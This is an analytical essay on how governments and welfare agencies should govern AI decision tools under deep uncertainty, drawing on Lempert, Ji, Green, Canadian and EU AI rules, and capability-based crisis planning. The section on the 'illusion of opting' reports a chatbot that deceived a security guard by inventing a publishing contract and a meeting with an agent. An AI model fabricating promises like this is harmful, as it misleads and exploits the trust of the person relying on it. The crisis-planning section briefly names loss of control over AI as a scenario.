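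Lempert (2014) responds to the argument about rival values in *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*. He would have analysts start with a wide range of views about ethics and about what counts as knowledge, find out which combinations of these views change the ranking of the options, and look for actions that do well under many of them. He also borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people can agree that one option is more just than another without agreeing on what a perfectly just society is.

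This works well for some comparisons. If one AI system is faster and cheaper than another and wrongly rejects fewer people, everyone who cares only about those three things will prefer it, whatever weight they give to each. When the options involve trade-offs, a calculation can at least show what the dispute is about. Suppose AI advice would save each of 1,000 applicants a week but wrongly reject five more of them. Anyone who thinks one wrongful rejection does less harm than making 200 people wait an extra week should then prefer the AI advice. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, average opinion was far more tolerant of wrongful rejections than that.

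But the survey does not show that average opinion has the authority to impose a rejection on the five. Some claimants may deny that any number of saved weeks could justify it, so the ratio of 200 to one would not matter to them. In the agency's worked example, AI advice did well across the futures but lost once claimants rescored a single outcome. Analysts can also include only the values that people can describe today, which leaves out any they form later. Lempert's methods can reduce the disagreement considerably, but someone still needs the authority to settle what remains.

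### The illusion of opting

Ji is most concerned about AI that leaves people thinking they have opted when they have not, which Ji calls the illusion of opting. People appear to make a meaningful choice about their future while losing the abilities they would need to make one. One example is a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, then told him he had a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% royalty, and gave him a place to meet the agent. Nobody came, because the chatbot had invented the whole arrangement. He printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

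The illusion can arise without falsehoods like these. Ji's other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs she hopes to get. Ji adapts two more of Ullmann-Margalit's terms to describe what can happen to such people. In conversion, a system shapes a future for someone, and she takes it to be her own before she has had room to test it. In drift, she follows one recommendation after another without noticing that she is committing herself. The claimant might drift into the warehouse job because it came first on the list and nobody mentioned nursing.

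Ji wants to protect the ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures, which the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai called a "meta-capacity". People develop it through institutions, role models, trusted guides and chances to experiment. Ji thinks most work on AI ethics starts too late to protect it. Researchers who study AI assistants usually assume that the user already has a goal. Those who study human oversight concentrate on the official who uses the system rather than the person the decision affects. Those who study recourse ask how a rejected applicant could be accepted, but not how acceptance came to be the aim.

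Ji proposes three imperatives for AI systems and the organisations that use them. One, existential honesty, requires them to disclose when a question concerns a future that nobody can know, which values they assume, and which alternatives they make harder to see. Publishing a margin of error isn't enough, because a system can be open about the odds of passing an exam while treating the exam as the obvious goal.

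Ecological rationality requires advice to suit the circumstances in which people receive it. A claimant with savings and a sister who works as a nurse can weigh the system's recommendation against other advice, but someone with neither may come to have no other guide to the future. Designers should therefore not assume that everyone has stable preferences, understands institutions equally well, or can recover from a mistake. Ji thinks that meeting this requirement takes more than consulting the people affected, who must also be able to keep deliberating and to change course.

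Counterfactual reparation concerns the alternatives people lost. If the claimant takes the warehouse job on the system's advice and the warehouse closes two years later, correcting her score will do little for her. This imperative would have required the agency to show her the alternatives before she committed, and to record the assumptions and values behind the advice. It would now require the agency to reopen the decision, take responsibility for any overconfident guidance, and help her get back onto the nursing course.

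Reparation is the most practical of the three, but it is hard to apply consistently with the rest of Ji's argument. If nobody could know how the claimant's life as a nurse would have gone, the agency cannot measure what she lost. It could still reopen the course, but it would need a rule about who qualifies. A more serious weakness is that Ji offers no test for the illusion. Someone who has opted and someone who has drifted may both accept a recommendation and say that they chose it. Ji accepts that families and teachers steer people too, and objects specifically to AI that turns a slow, revisable process into a quick, closed path, but gives no evidence of how often that happens.

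### Does an argument about life choices apply to public policy?

Ji writes about "persons and groups" and mentions collective action, but both examples, and most of the philosophy behind them, concern individuals. Some of the argument does not apply to institutions. Paul's difficulty arises because one person has to choose without having had the experience. A welfare agency can ask claimants in another city what it is like to deal with such a system, or try it in one office first. Its council can include both people who have lived on benefits and people who have not. A government is in something like the position of Paul's chooser only when a policy has no precedent.

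An official also chooses mostly for other people. The claimant who becomes a nurse may regret it, but the choice was hers, and Ji wants it to stay hers. A policymaker cannot justify a policy to claimants by saying that she has made it her own. Rittel and Webber argued that goals in public policy are unsettled mainly because people disagree. A policy also needs authorisation from those who will live under it. These points support an institutional response more directly than an argument about self-discovery does.

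Ji's account of drift applies well to public bodies. An agency could start with a pilot, extend the contract, and leave posts empty as caseworkers retire. Three years later, nobody would remember the old procedure, even though the agency never formally decided to abandon it. Amsterdam likewise worked on Smart Check for years before the council heard of it.

Policies can also change people's values. Applicants who get used to an answer within a day may find a three-week wait intolerable, and may care less about speaking to a person. If most of them then approved of the system in a survey, this would be weak evidence that adopting it had been wise, because the system would have helped form their opinion.

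### Scores that make uncertainty look like risk

An AI system can produce a precise number whether or not it has good grounds for one. If officials take precision as a sign that somebody knows the odds, they will underestimate what they don't know and stop looking for it. Ji describes this as recasting radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty.

Suppose a caseworker's screen shows a 30% risk that an applicant has undeclared income. The figure might mean that 30 of 100 very similar applicants had some. But the screen would look the same if this applicant were unlike anyone in the training data and several reasonable models gave estimates between 5% and 55%, with 30% in the middle. The figure would then be closer to a guess than a measured risk, and the caseworker would have good reason to find out more.

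Officials appear to follow scores closely. *Governing with AI* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spanish police followed the risk score from an algorithm for combating gender-based violence in 95% of cases, when they should have treated it as one of several inputs. The figure alone does not show that the police were wrong to agree so often, because the score may usually have been right, or the officers might have reached the same view without it. The mammogram experiment is better evidence, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists accepted most of the wrong ones.

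People who build tools for deep uncertainty largely share the worry, and Lempert recommends using several models together. The agency could likewise show caseworkers the range from 5% to 55%, or give no score for unfamiliar cases. These measures address the part of the objection about misleading numbers, but they do not help when the uncertainty is about values, because the claimant cannot learn from a range of incomes whether she would like the work.

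The other technical reply is that an agency can be falsely certain even without tools. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) summarises research finding that organisations under uncertainty look for solutions close to the ones they already have, repeat their routines, and deal with whatever their attention allows. A welfare agency might spend a year pursuing the kind of fraud that made the news in January. Its habits may hide uncertainty even better than a score does, because nobody has written down the assumptions behind them for others to question.

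This reply is fair but has little direct evidence. The research describes how organisations behave, but does not compare agencies that use decision-support tools with those that don't. A tool can also preserve a habit, as when a model is trained on caseworkers' past suspicions. Still, the reply shows that critics should compare the score with what caseworkers would do without it, rather than with what an official who admits ignorance would do.

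### The power to choose proxies and options

Before a tool calculates anything, someone must decide what outcome it will predict, which data will represent that outcome, and which options it will compare. These choices favour some people over others, so whoever makes them exercises power before any official sees a result. Making the tool more accurate does not make that power legitimate. If the welfare agency asks only which applications to investigate, the system will never recommend simplifying a form that honest people keep getting wrong. Even adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option ranks first, as the regret calculations showed.

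In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a related case against "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *AI cannot predict the future*, by two members of the team, the researchers found 47 real applications in 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data competitions, and selected the eight most consequential. They also drew seven criticisms from more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of AI in decisions about people, to check against each application.

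Wang and colleagues criticize predictive optimization for, among other things, the gap between what the data measure and what the institution cares about, and the difficulty of contesting a decision. They conclude that it fails "on its own terms" because its flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They think these flaws are widespread and hard to fix with technology, so people should regard any such system as illegitimate until its developer explains how it avoids them.

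Many of these criticisms would also apply to human decisions. A judge who refuses bail is also making a prediction. A caseworker may treat a nervous manner as a sign of dishonesty without noticing, whereas developers can inspect a proxy in a program and replace it. Liu and colleagues cite a work whose title makes this point, *Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people*. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) suggests how to begin. It takes from the social sciences the idea of validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, and turns it into questions for a team to discuss and document before it builds a system. The team at the welfare agency might ask whether "investigated and penalised in the past" is a good measure of fraud, or mostly reflects whom caseworkers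 used to suspect.

Asking such questions can expose a bad proxy, but it doesn't establish who may reject it. Wang and colleagues' burden of proof goes further by making approval depend on the answers. Amsterdam in effect accepted a similar burden when it piloted Smart Check, and it abandoned the system when the results were poor. The city imposed the test through its institutions, but it needed data and statistics to learn that the system had failed.

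The argument about power applies to public participation as well as to models. Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, distinguishes appraising a technology from committing to use it. An appraisal closes down debate if it presents one course of action as the answer, and opens it up if it shows how the answer depends on assumptions and values. An analyst at the welfare agency would close down debate by reporting only that AI advice is best, and open it up by adding that this holds only for people who find the late discovery of errors tolerable. A panel of claimants could also do either, depending on whether it had to deliver a single recommendation.

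Stirling argues that the sponsors of an appraisal can bend analysis and participation equally easily to their own purposes, whether they want support for a decision they have already made or cover for whatever they decide later. If he is right, moving a decision from a model to a meeting does not remove the power to frame it. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he still defends public engagement as more rigorous as well as more democratic. Claimants might, for instance, know of failures that no analyst had listed.

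### A deliberative process for policymakers

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) offers governments a procedure for deciding whether and how to respond to an AI system. Fourie contrasts technical and deliberative policymaking. In the technical approach, officials define a problem, gather evidence, choose a remedy and measure its effect, ideally in a randomised trial. In the deliberative approach, people work out together, through argument, what the problem is and what would count as an effect. Fourie thinks the technical approach suits clear problems with direct remedies, but that AI policy is too ambiguous and contested for it.

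Fourie's procedure is a way to assess how an AI system affects people's freedom. Freedom as capability concerns what people are able to do and be, with health and education as starting points. Freedom as opportunity concerns the constraints and options around them, such as jobs, inequality and the quality of institutions. Fourie takes the starting points from the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' list of aims for social progress. The procedure has three stages, which he calls spaces.

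| Space | What people do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinative | Set the mandate and the rules, select participants, appoint facilitators | Terms of reference, list of stakeholders, process charter |
| Communicative | Learn about the system, agree on definitions, judge its effects | Briefing, working definitions, log of arguments |
| Decision | Check that the process was fair, combine the judgements, decide by the agreed rule | Decision record with dissenting views, public report |

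The participants are policymakers, affected people, independent experts, the system's developers, and interpreters who explain the technology and help affected people express their views. Anyone who feels affected can respond to an open invitation. For each topic, participants judge, without using numbers, whether the system clearly enables people, clearly constrains them, or does some of both. At the welfare agency, they might agree that faster payments clearly help people out of poverty but disagree about whether secret flags are compatible with just institutions.

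Fourie does not report a trial of the procedure, and he expects it to take a lot of time. Stirling's warning also applies, because policymakers are the main participants when the group sets its mandate and when it decides. If the mandate is to discuss how to introduce the AI system, the option of having no system is excluded before the discussion starts, even if some claimants want it. As safeguards, Fourie includes representatives of the affected people in all three spaces and requires the final report to include unresolved disagreements.

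The process has no step for finding out whether a shared belief about the future is wrong. For example, the participants might all expect few applicants to game the system. An exploratory model could show what would happen if many did, and the participants could then revise their judgements. Lempert already describes his own approach as a participatory process of "deliberation with analysis", which fits neither of Fourie's two categories. Fourie intends his process to complement assessments of risk, so his position is closer to Lempert's than the contrast between technical and deliberative policymaking suggests.

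### Someone who can answer for the decision

Officials who impose a burden on people owe them reasons, and a remedy if the decision was wrong. An AI system can generate an explanation, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation, lose its post or pay compensation. An institution must therefore determine which people are accountable in these ways. This matters more under deep uncertainty, because some well-made decisions will turn out badly. An official cannot promise a good outcome, but the institution can require her to defend her reasons, look for errors and correct them.

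In Michigan, an AI system falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. Régis and colleagues report that only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government's AI system harms someone. Formal duties may also be of little use to the person harmed. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency's duties from rights that an affected person can invoke. Under North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, agencies should notify people whom AI may affect, but the framework expressly creates no enforceable right. A claimant who received no notice could not use it to demand one. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and examined 49 governance documents from 19 states. They warn that public lists of AI systems could win people's trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision.

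The people who supply a tool may also be held accountable for it. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) requires them to give a justification that convinces the people they advise, and to actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. Any justification remains provisional. By this standard COMPAS is illegitimate, because relevant criticisms of the assumptions behind its score are disregarded.

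Some technical methods, such as the automated search for counterexamples in the carbon tax study, come close to meeting the condition about counterarguments. Tools can also make an official easier to question. If the agency's director decides by instinct to keep the caseworkers, her critics have little to examine. A stress test would give them a table of assumptions, results and rejected options.

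The reply is a good one, but institutions are still needed, because claimants can use such a table only if they can obtain it and someone is required to respond. Assigning responsibility does not guarantee a good decision. An agency might make a caseworker answerable for hundreds of flags a week that she has no time to check. The errors would then continue, even though claimants would have someone to blame.

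### Institutional capacity

The remaining argument, about results, comes from Régis and colleagues, who claim that the success of AI in government is a governance challenge and "not a technical one". They reason that AI mostly amplifies what already exists, so automation will help an agency with confusing rules, incompatible databases and too few staff make the same mistakes faster. A well-run agency can tell when a system is likely to fail and has a fallback ready. They also think that governments depend too heavily on a few vendors, who hold much of the expertise and may refuse to let officials inspect the tools their governments have bought.

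They therefore want governments to redesign services around real problems before automating them, train staff, bargain jointly with vendors, and build in transparency and accountability. They think waiting to adopt AI until every risk has gone would be a mistake, because public services would fall further behind the private sector and lose more of the public's confidence.

The brief came out of a week-long meeting of experts in Rome, and supports its claim with cases and statistics. One of the statistics arguably counts against the claim. The brief cites an OECD figure that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other projects. If the same organisations run both kinds of project, their general competence cannot explain the difference, so something about AI must contribute, whether it is the technology, its novelty or a lack of the particular skills it requires. Of these, only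 the lack of skills is a problem of institutional capacity.

The concentration of vendors also makes the claim hard to test. If most governments buy similar systems from the same few companies, their results will differ mainly because the governments differ. A researcher would then find that institutions explain almost all of the variation in results, even if a better system would have helped every government greatly. To compare the effects of institutions and tools, she would need to study agencies that used different tools under similar conditions, as well as different agencies that used similar tools.

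A technical reply is that tools can supply some of the missing capacity. Canada's federal government received 11,000 submissions when it consulted the public on its AI strategy, and used AI to translate and summarise them. A small department could hardly have read them all in time. Someone would still have to check whether the summaries dropped unusual views, but that takes far less work than reading every submission. Weak institutions might therefore gain more than strong ones from some tools, but other tools, such as an automated fraud detector, would be especially dangerous for weak institutions to use.

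### Does it follow that institutions matter most?

All five arguments give reasons to think that tools are not enough, but they don't establish that institutions matter most, because both can be necessary and their relative importance can vary from place to place. Suppose the quality of an agency's decisions is *R* = *T* × *I*, where *T* is the quality of its tools and *I* the quality of its institutions, both between 0 and 1. An agency with *T* = 0.8 and *I* = 0.3 scores 0.24. Raising *I* by 0.1 would lift the score to 0.32, while raising *T* by the same amount would lift it only to 0.27. For an agency with the two values reversed, better tools would be the better investment if both improvements cost the same. Real decisions don't follow a formula this simple, but the example shows why an agency can't decide what to improve next just from knowing that tools are not enough.

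Institutions are not enough either, so someone could use the same reasoning to argue that the main remedy is technical. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) write that efforts to widen participation in science and innovation have had some successes but have often struggled to make technology more just or more responsive to society. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal requirements on AI, in which implementation could be verified from public records for fewer than 40%. They take the title of their paper from Sen, who used the Sanskrit words *niti* for rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what those institutions deliver to people. For example, an agency with admirable rules could still wrongly reject thousands of claimants.

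The arguments about goals, power and responsibility give institutions a kind of priority. People with the authority to do so must settle what a calculation should aim at, which options it may consider and who will answer for it before its result can bind anyone. More computing power cannot replace that authorisation. These arguments concern who has the right to decide, however, so they do not settle how an agency should spend additional money. The arguments about scores and capacity do concern results, but their supporters have not yet produced the comparative evidence needed to support them.

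Suppose the welfare agency's council gains the power to stop the AI system whenever wrongful rejections become too common. That settles who decides, but the council will not know when to use its power unless somebody rechecks a sample of the rejections and estimates the error rate.

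## What would institutional redesign consist of?

A redesigned institution would be able to stop the AI system, repay claimants who lost money through a mistake, and prepare for failures that nobody expected. Supporters of the institutional response have proposed arrangements for all of this, and Canada and the European Union have written parts of them into their rules for AI.

### Appeal, records and repair

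Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. A rejected claimant first needs to know that an AI system played a part in the decision, and then she needs a reason specific enough to dispute. If the agency says that her bank records show a second income, she can reply that the payments were a loan from her sister. Her evidence must then go to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and can reverse it. If she wins, the agency should pay what it owes her and correct her file, including any copies it sent to other departments.

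Canada's federal rules cover the early steps fairly well. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by how serious and reversible their effects are. For all but the lowest level, departments must tell people in advance that an automated system will be involved. At higher levels, they must also tell anyone refused a benefit why they were refused and how to challenge the decision.

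The directive applies even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that sort applications by machine-defined criteria, and pilots that affect real people. The guide also counts opening an investigation into someone as an administrative decision. Amsterdam could not have exempted Smart Check from these rules by concluding that it involved no automated decision-making. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit.

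The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, grants this right to anyone affected by a decision that relies on certain "high-risk" systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A system that judges eligibility for benefits would normally be high-risk, but a claimant whom the system only refers to an investigator would have to show that the investigation itself affected her significantly.

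An explanation is also only a means to an appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision, but Article 86 does not create a procedure for doing so. The EU's data protection law does let people contest decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could try the same argument about a fraud flag.

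Appeals can still help only the people who file them. Suppose the agency wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win. The other 920 remain wrongly rejected.

A record of the assumptions behind each decision would help with the 920. If the sister's loan shows that the system treats every transfer from a relative as income, the agency can search for everyone it rejected on that basis and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain. Canadian departments must document the decisions their systems make. They must also publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch and update it when the system changes. The assessment sets out the system's risks and determines its impact level. However, the senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for completing it, and may want the system to go ahead. The record could be more useful if officials had to date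 each assumption and say, before any results came in, what would count against it.

The law is weakest on redress for harm. Canada's directive requires departments to inform people of whatever recourse already exists, but provides no compensation itself. The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for harm caused by AI but withdrew them in 2025. Michigan agreed in 2022 to a $20 million settlement over the false accusations its unemployment system had generated between 2013 and 2015. The settlement averages about $500 for each person falsely accused, before legal fees, and some of them had waited nine years.

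An agency could avoid much of that delay by setting a scale of payments before it launches a system, and by paying without requiring claimants to prove negligence. This would partly provide the reparation that Ji asks for, and the agency would cover the cost of errors from its own budget. It could also make officials slower to admit errors, so someone outside the agency would have to decide when one had occurred.

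### Oversight of the agency

Lawmakers often try to guard against machine errors by requiring a person to check the machine. In Canada, a human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The mammogram experiment suggests that automation bias makes human oversight a doubtful safeguard.

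The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people assigned to check them.

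Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

Under the second requirement, an outside evaluator might test the welfare agency's claim that its caseworkers will catch at least 80% of wrongful flags. The evaluator mixes 100 files known to be wrongly flagged into the ordinary workload. If the caseworkers catch 62, their true rate, allowing for chance, is probably between 52% and 72%, so the agency has not shown what it claimed. The evaluator would also need to include correctly flagged files, since a caseworker who dismissed every flag would catch all the wrong ones.

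Existing law contains parts of this procedure. A Canadian directive requires departments to have one outside expert review a system at the second impact level and two at the higher levels, and to publish the review or a summary before launch. A department's most senior official approves systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves those at the fourth. But the directive does not require anyone to measure whether the human check catches errors.

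Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies in the EU will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe how people will oversee the system, but need not prove by experiment that the oversight works. National governments might add that requirement. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the assessment is a minimum standard and that member states' authorities may examine systems more strictly.

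Green's proposal could block a system even when caseworkers make more mistakes without it. The agency can address this by also giving the test files to caseworkers who see no flags and comparing the results. That doubles the cost of the test, which a small town may be unable to afford, although several towns that buy the same product could share one.

Good results can also fade, because caseworkers who know that an evaluator is watching may read files more carefully than they will a year later, when each has 300 flags a week. The agency would have to repeat the test without warning for as long as it used the system. The public review could become a formality if councillors receive a 200-page report a week before the vote, after the contract is signed.

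Most of the EU's own requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed several of them.

| Provision | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Article 86) | The user of a high-risk system explains its role in a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
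| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developers make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as access to essential services; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |

The first date is open to dispute because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself. Until December 2027, an agency might argue that Article 86 does not apply to its systems because none is legally high-risk yet. A claimant might answer that it does apply because it refers directly to the Act's list of uses.

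Systems already in use have longer to comply. If the welfare agency's system was in service before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the agency has until 2 August 2030. This spares public bodies from replacing working systems in a hurry. But it also gives an agency a reason to buy a system before the 2027 date, and then to put off any redesign large enough to make the full rules apply, even one that would fix a known fault.

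### The evidence dilemma

Whenever governments make rules for AI, they face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, December 2026) gives several reasons why the evidence is thin: there is little history to learn from, models change quickly, they do not always behave in use as they did in tests, and companies know more about their systems than governments do. For example, officials may know that AI can help with some kinds of cyberattack but not how many more attacks to expect.

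The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to control while it is new, when nobody can yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Giving a rule a review date makes it less risky to act early. Suppose a ban on automated fraud flags costs a city €2 million a year in extra staff and turns out to be unnecessary. If nobody reviews the ban for ten years, the mistake costs €20 million. A compulsory review after two years limits the cost to €4 million, provided the review reaches the right answer and the council acts on it at once. Similarly, a city that allows the flags for two years and must vote again to continue limits how long a harmful system can run. A review date does not protect people who are harmed before it, such as someone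 who loses her home in the first six months.

A city that bans the system also collects no evidence about how it would have performed. The Omnibus partly addresses this problem through regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which developers can test a system for a limited time under official supervision. Every member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. A sandbox can reveal technical faults and legal problems, but a few hundred supervised cases will show little about how applicants adapt over several years.

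### Review dates and triggers

Xavier combines both devices in his framework for public bodies. Each body would review its AI arrangements every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses, model changes and its dependence on suppliers. Between reviews, rules agreed in advance would take effect automatically. Certain incidents, for instance, would require the body to restrict access, bring in an independent reviewer or suspend the system. He wants the arrangements to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates.

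Setting a trigger requires weighing the risk of needless suspensions against the risk of missing real problems. Suppose the agency rechecks 200 randomly chosen rejections each month and suspends the system if 11 or more (over 5%) prove wrong. If the true error rate is a tolerable 3%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 4% of months, and the chance of at least one needless suspension in a year is nearly 40%. If the true rate is 8%, the trigger will fail to go off in about 7% of months. Waiting for two bad months in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm in any year to below 2%, but claimants would then always face at least one more month of errors. The council has to decide which of these mistakes is worse, and should do so before the first results arrive.

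People may also dispute whether a trigger has been reached. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that such disagreements have blocked joint action on climate change and expect the same with thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. AI developers' published thresholds differ considerably, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a company has crossed one. The welfare agency has a smaller version of this problem if its own staff decide which rejections were wrong.

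Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a review every two years, and the government has made good use of this clause. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced changes after the third review. By autumn 2024 officials were consulting on further changes, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). This is a better record than many review clauses achieve, partly because the directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, which it can change without an act of parliament.

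The AI Act also requires regular reviews of its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The European Commission published the first review on 22 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission found no immediate need to change the high-risk list and thought it too early to judge the bans. But it identified a possible gap, since the Act did not expressly prohibit AI systems that produce sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus added a ban on such systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The review may have had little influence on the ban, because Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the Omnibus in the same month the review was published.

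### The pacing problem

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. It differs from the evidence dilemma because a government that knew exactly what harm a system does could still respond late. Drafting a law, negotiating it and hiring inspectors all take time.

The AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses such as benefits were due two years later. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months because, according to its preamble, the technical standards developers would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Member states should have named those authorities by August 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found only eight countries on the Commission's list of official contact points, three of them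 provisionally.

The amendment passed comparatively quickly, becoming law about eight months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The work that must be done before anyone can apply a law was slower, and review clauses do little to speed it up. If the welfare agency's trigger is met but the agency has not kept the staff or forms for the old procedure, it cannot suspend the system the next day.

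Adaptive rules can also change in the direction that regulated organisations prefer. The original Act required developers and users of AI to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Commission had heard that the stricter duty burdened firms, especially small ones. That may well be right, but firms are better organised than benefit claimants to take part in a consultation every two years.

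Adaptive rules therefore address the evidence dilemma better than they address the pacing problem. They make it less risky to act on weak evidence, as long as the effects are reversible and somebody is collecting better evidence. They reduce delay only when officials have authority, money and a practised procedure in place before the trigger is reached.

### Preparing for crises nobody has predicted

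Some measures are useful whichever prediction proves right. In a guide published in 2026 with support from Mila, the Montreal AI institute, three researchers ask policymakers to focus less on the probability of each harm and more on society's resilience. As the OECD article summarises the guide, governments should reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm, and stay able to adapt as they learn more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly calls for stronger critical infrastructure and for institutions able to respond to new threats, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

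The welfare agency might reduce vulnerability by paying every applicant a basic emergency sum while an investigation continues, so that a false accusation does not lead to an eviction. It could limit the spread of errors by capping how many payments the system may stop in a day and by not passing the system's flags to the tax office or the police. To keep its ability to adapt, it could have caseworkers process some applications each week without the system. The agency can do all of this without knowing what will go wrong. But resilience costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a finance director looking for savings may cut it first. Officials could also use resilience to justify adopting a bad system, arguing that people will survive its mistakes.

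Mengesha and colleagues think governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact to decide which preparations to pay for. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

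Their alternative, capability-based planning, comes from defence and emergency management. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, such as shutting down a data centre or calling an emergency meeting with other governments. They then favour capabilities that would be valuable in many possible futures or give cheap protection against the worst ones.

The method starts with a varied set of scenarios. The researchers chose four kinds of crisis, namely loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, they asked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. This is meant to prevent the bias of an American exercise in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

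Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. They record whether it applies (*A*), whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether it is necessary because nothing else could replace it (*N*). They also score its effectiveness (*E*) and its harm to others (*X*) from 1 to 3. Each scenario has a severity (*S*), where 2 means a global catastrophe and 3 a threat to human existence. The two criteria become two counts:

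- No-regret: the number of scenarios where *A* holds, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2.
- Insurance: the number of scenarios where *N* holds, *E* ≥ 2 and *S* ≥ 2.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities. The abilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule they tried. If that result holds, governments that disagree about AI risk could still agree on which capabilities to build first. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions stopped the crisis in 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI system already in use stopped it in 32%. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were irreplaceable, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail.

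The researchers treat these rankings as tentative, since they gave the ratings themselves and rated each capability no more than twice. The counts also give every scenario the same weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the result, just as the splitting of futures did in the agency's worked example. A capability defined as broadly as "mobilise institutions" will apply in almost every scenario, partly because it is vague. Neither formula includes the price of a capability, although the second criterion requires low-cost protection, so a government would need to add a budget before it could use the list.

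The idea is well established. The United States has derived a national list of target capabilities from planning scenarios. In 2026 Britain assessed 23 response capabilities across government and, for the first time, assigned a team to challenge the findings. Neither exercise was specifically about AI.

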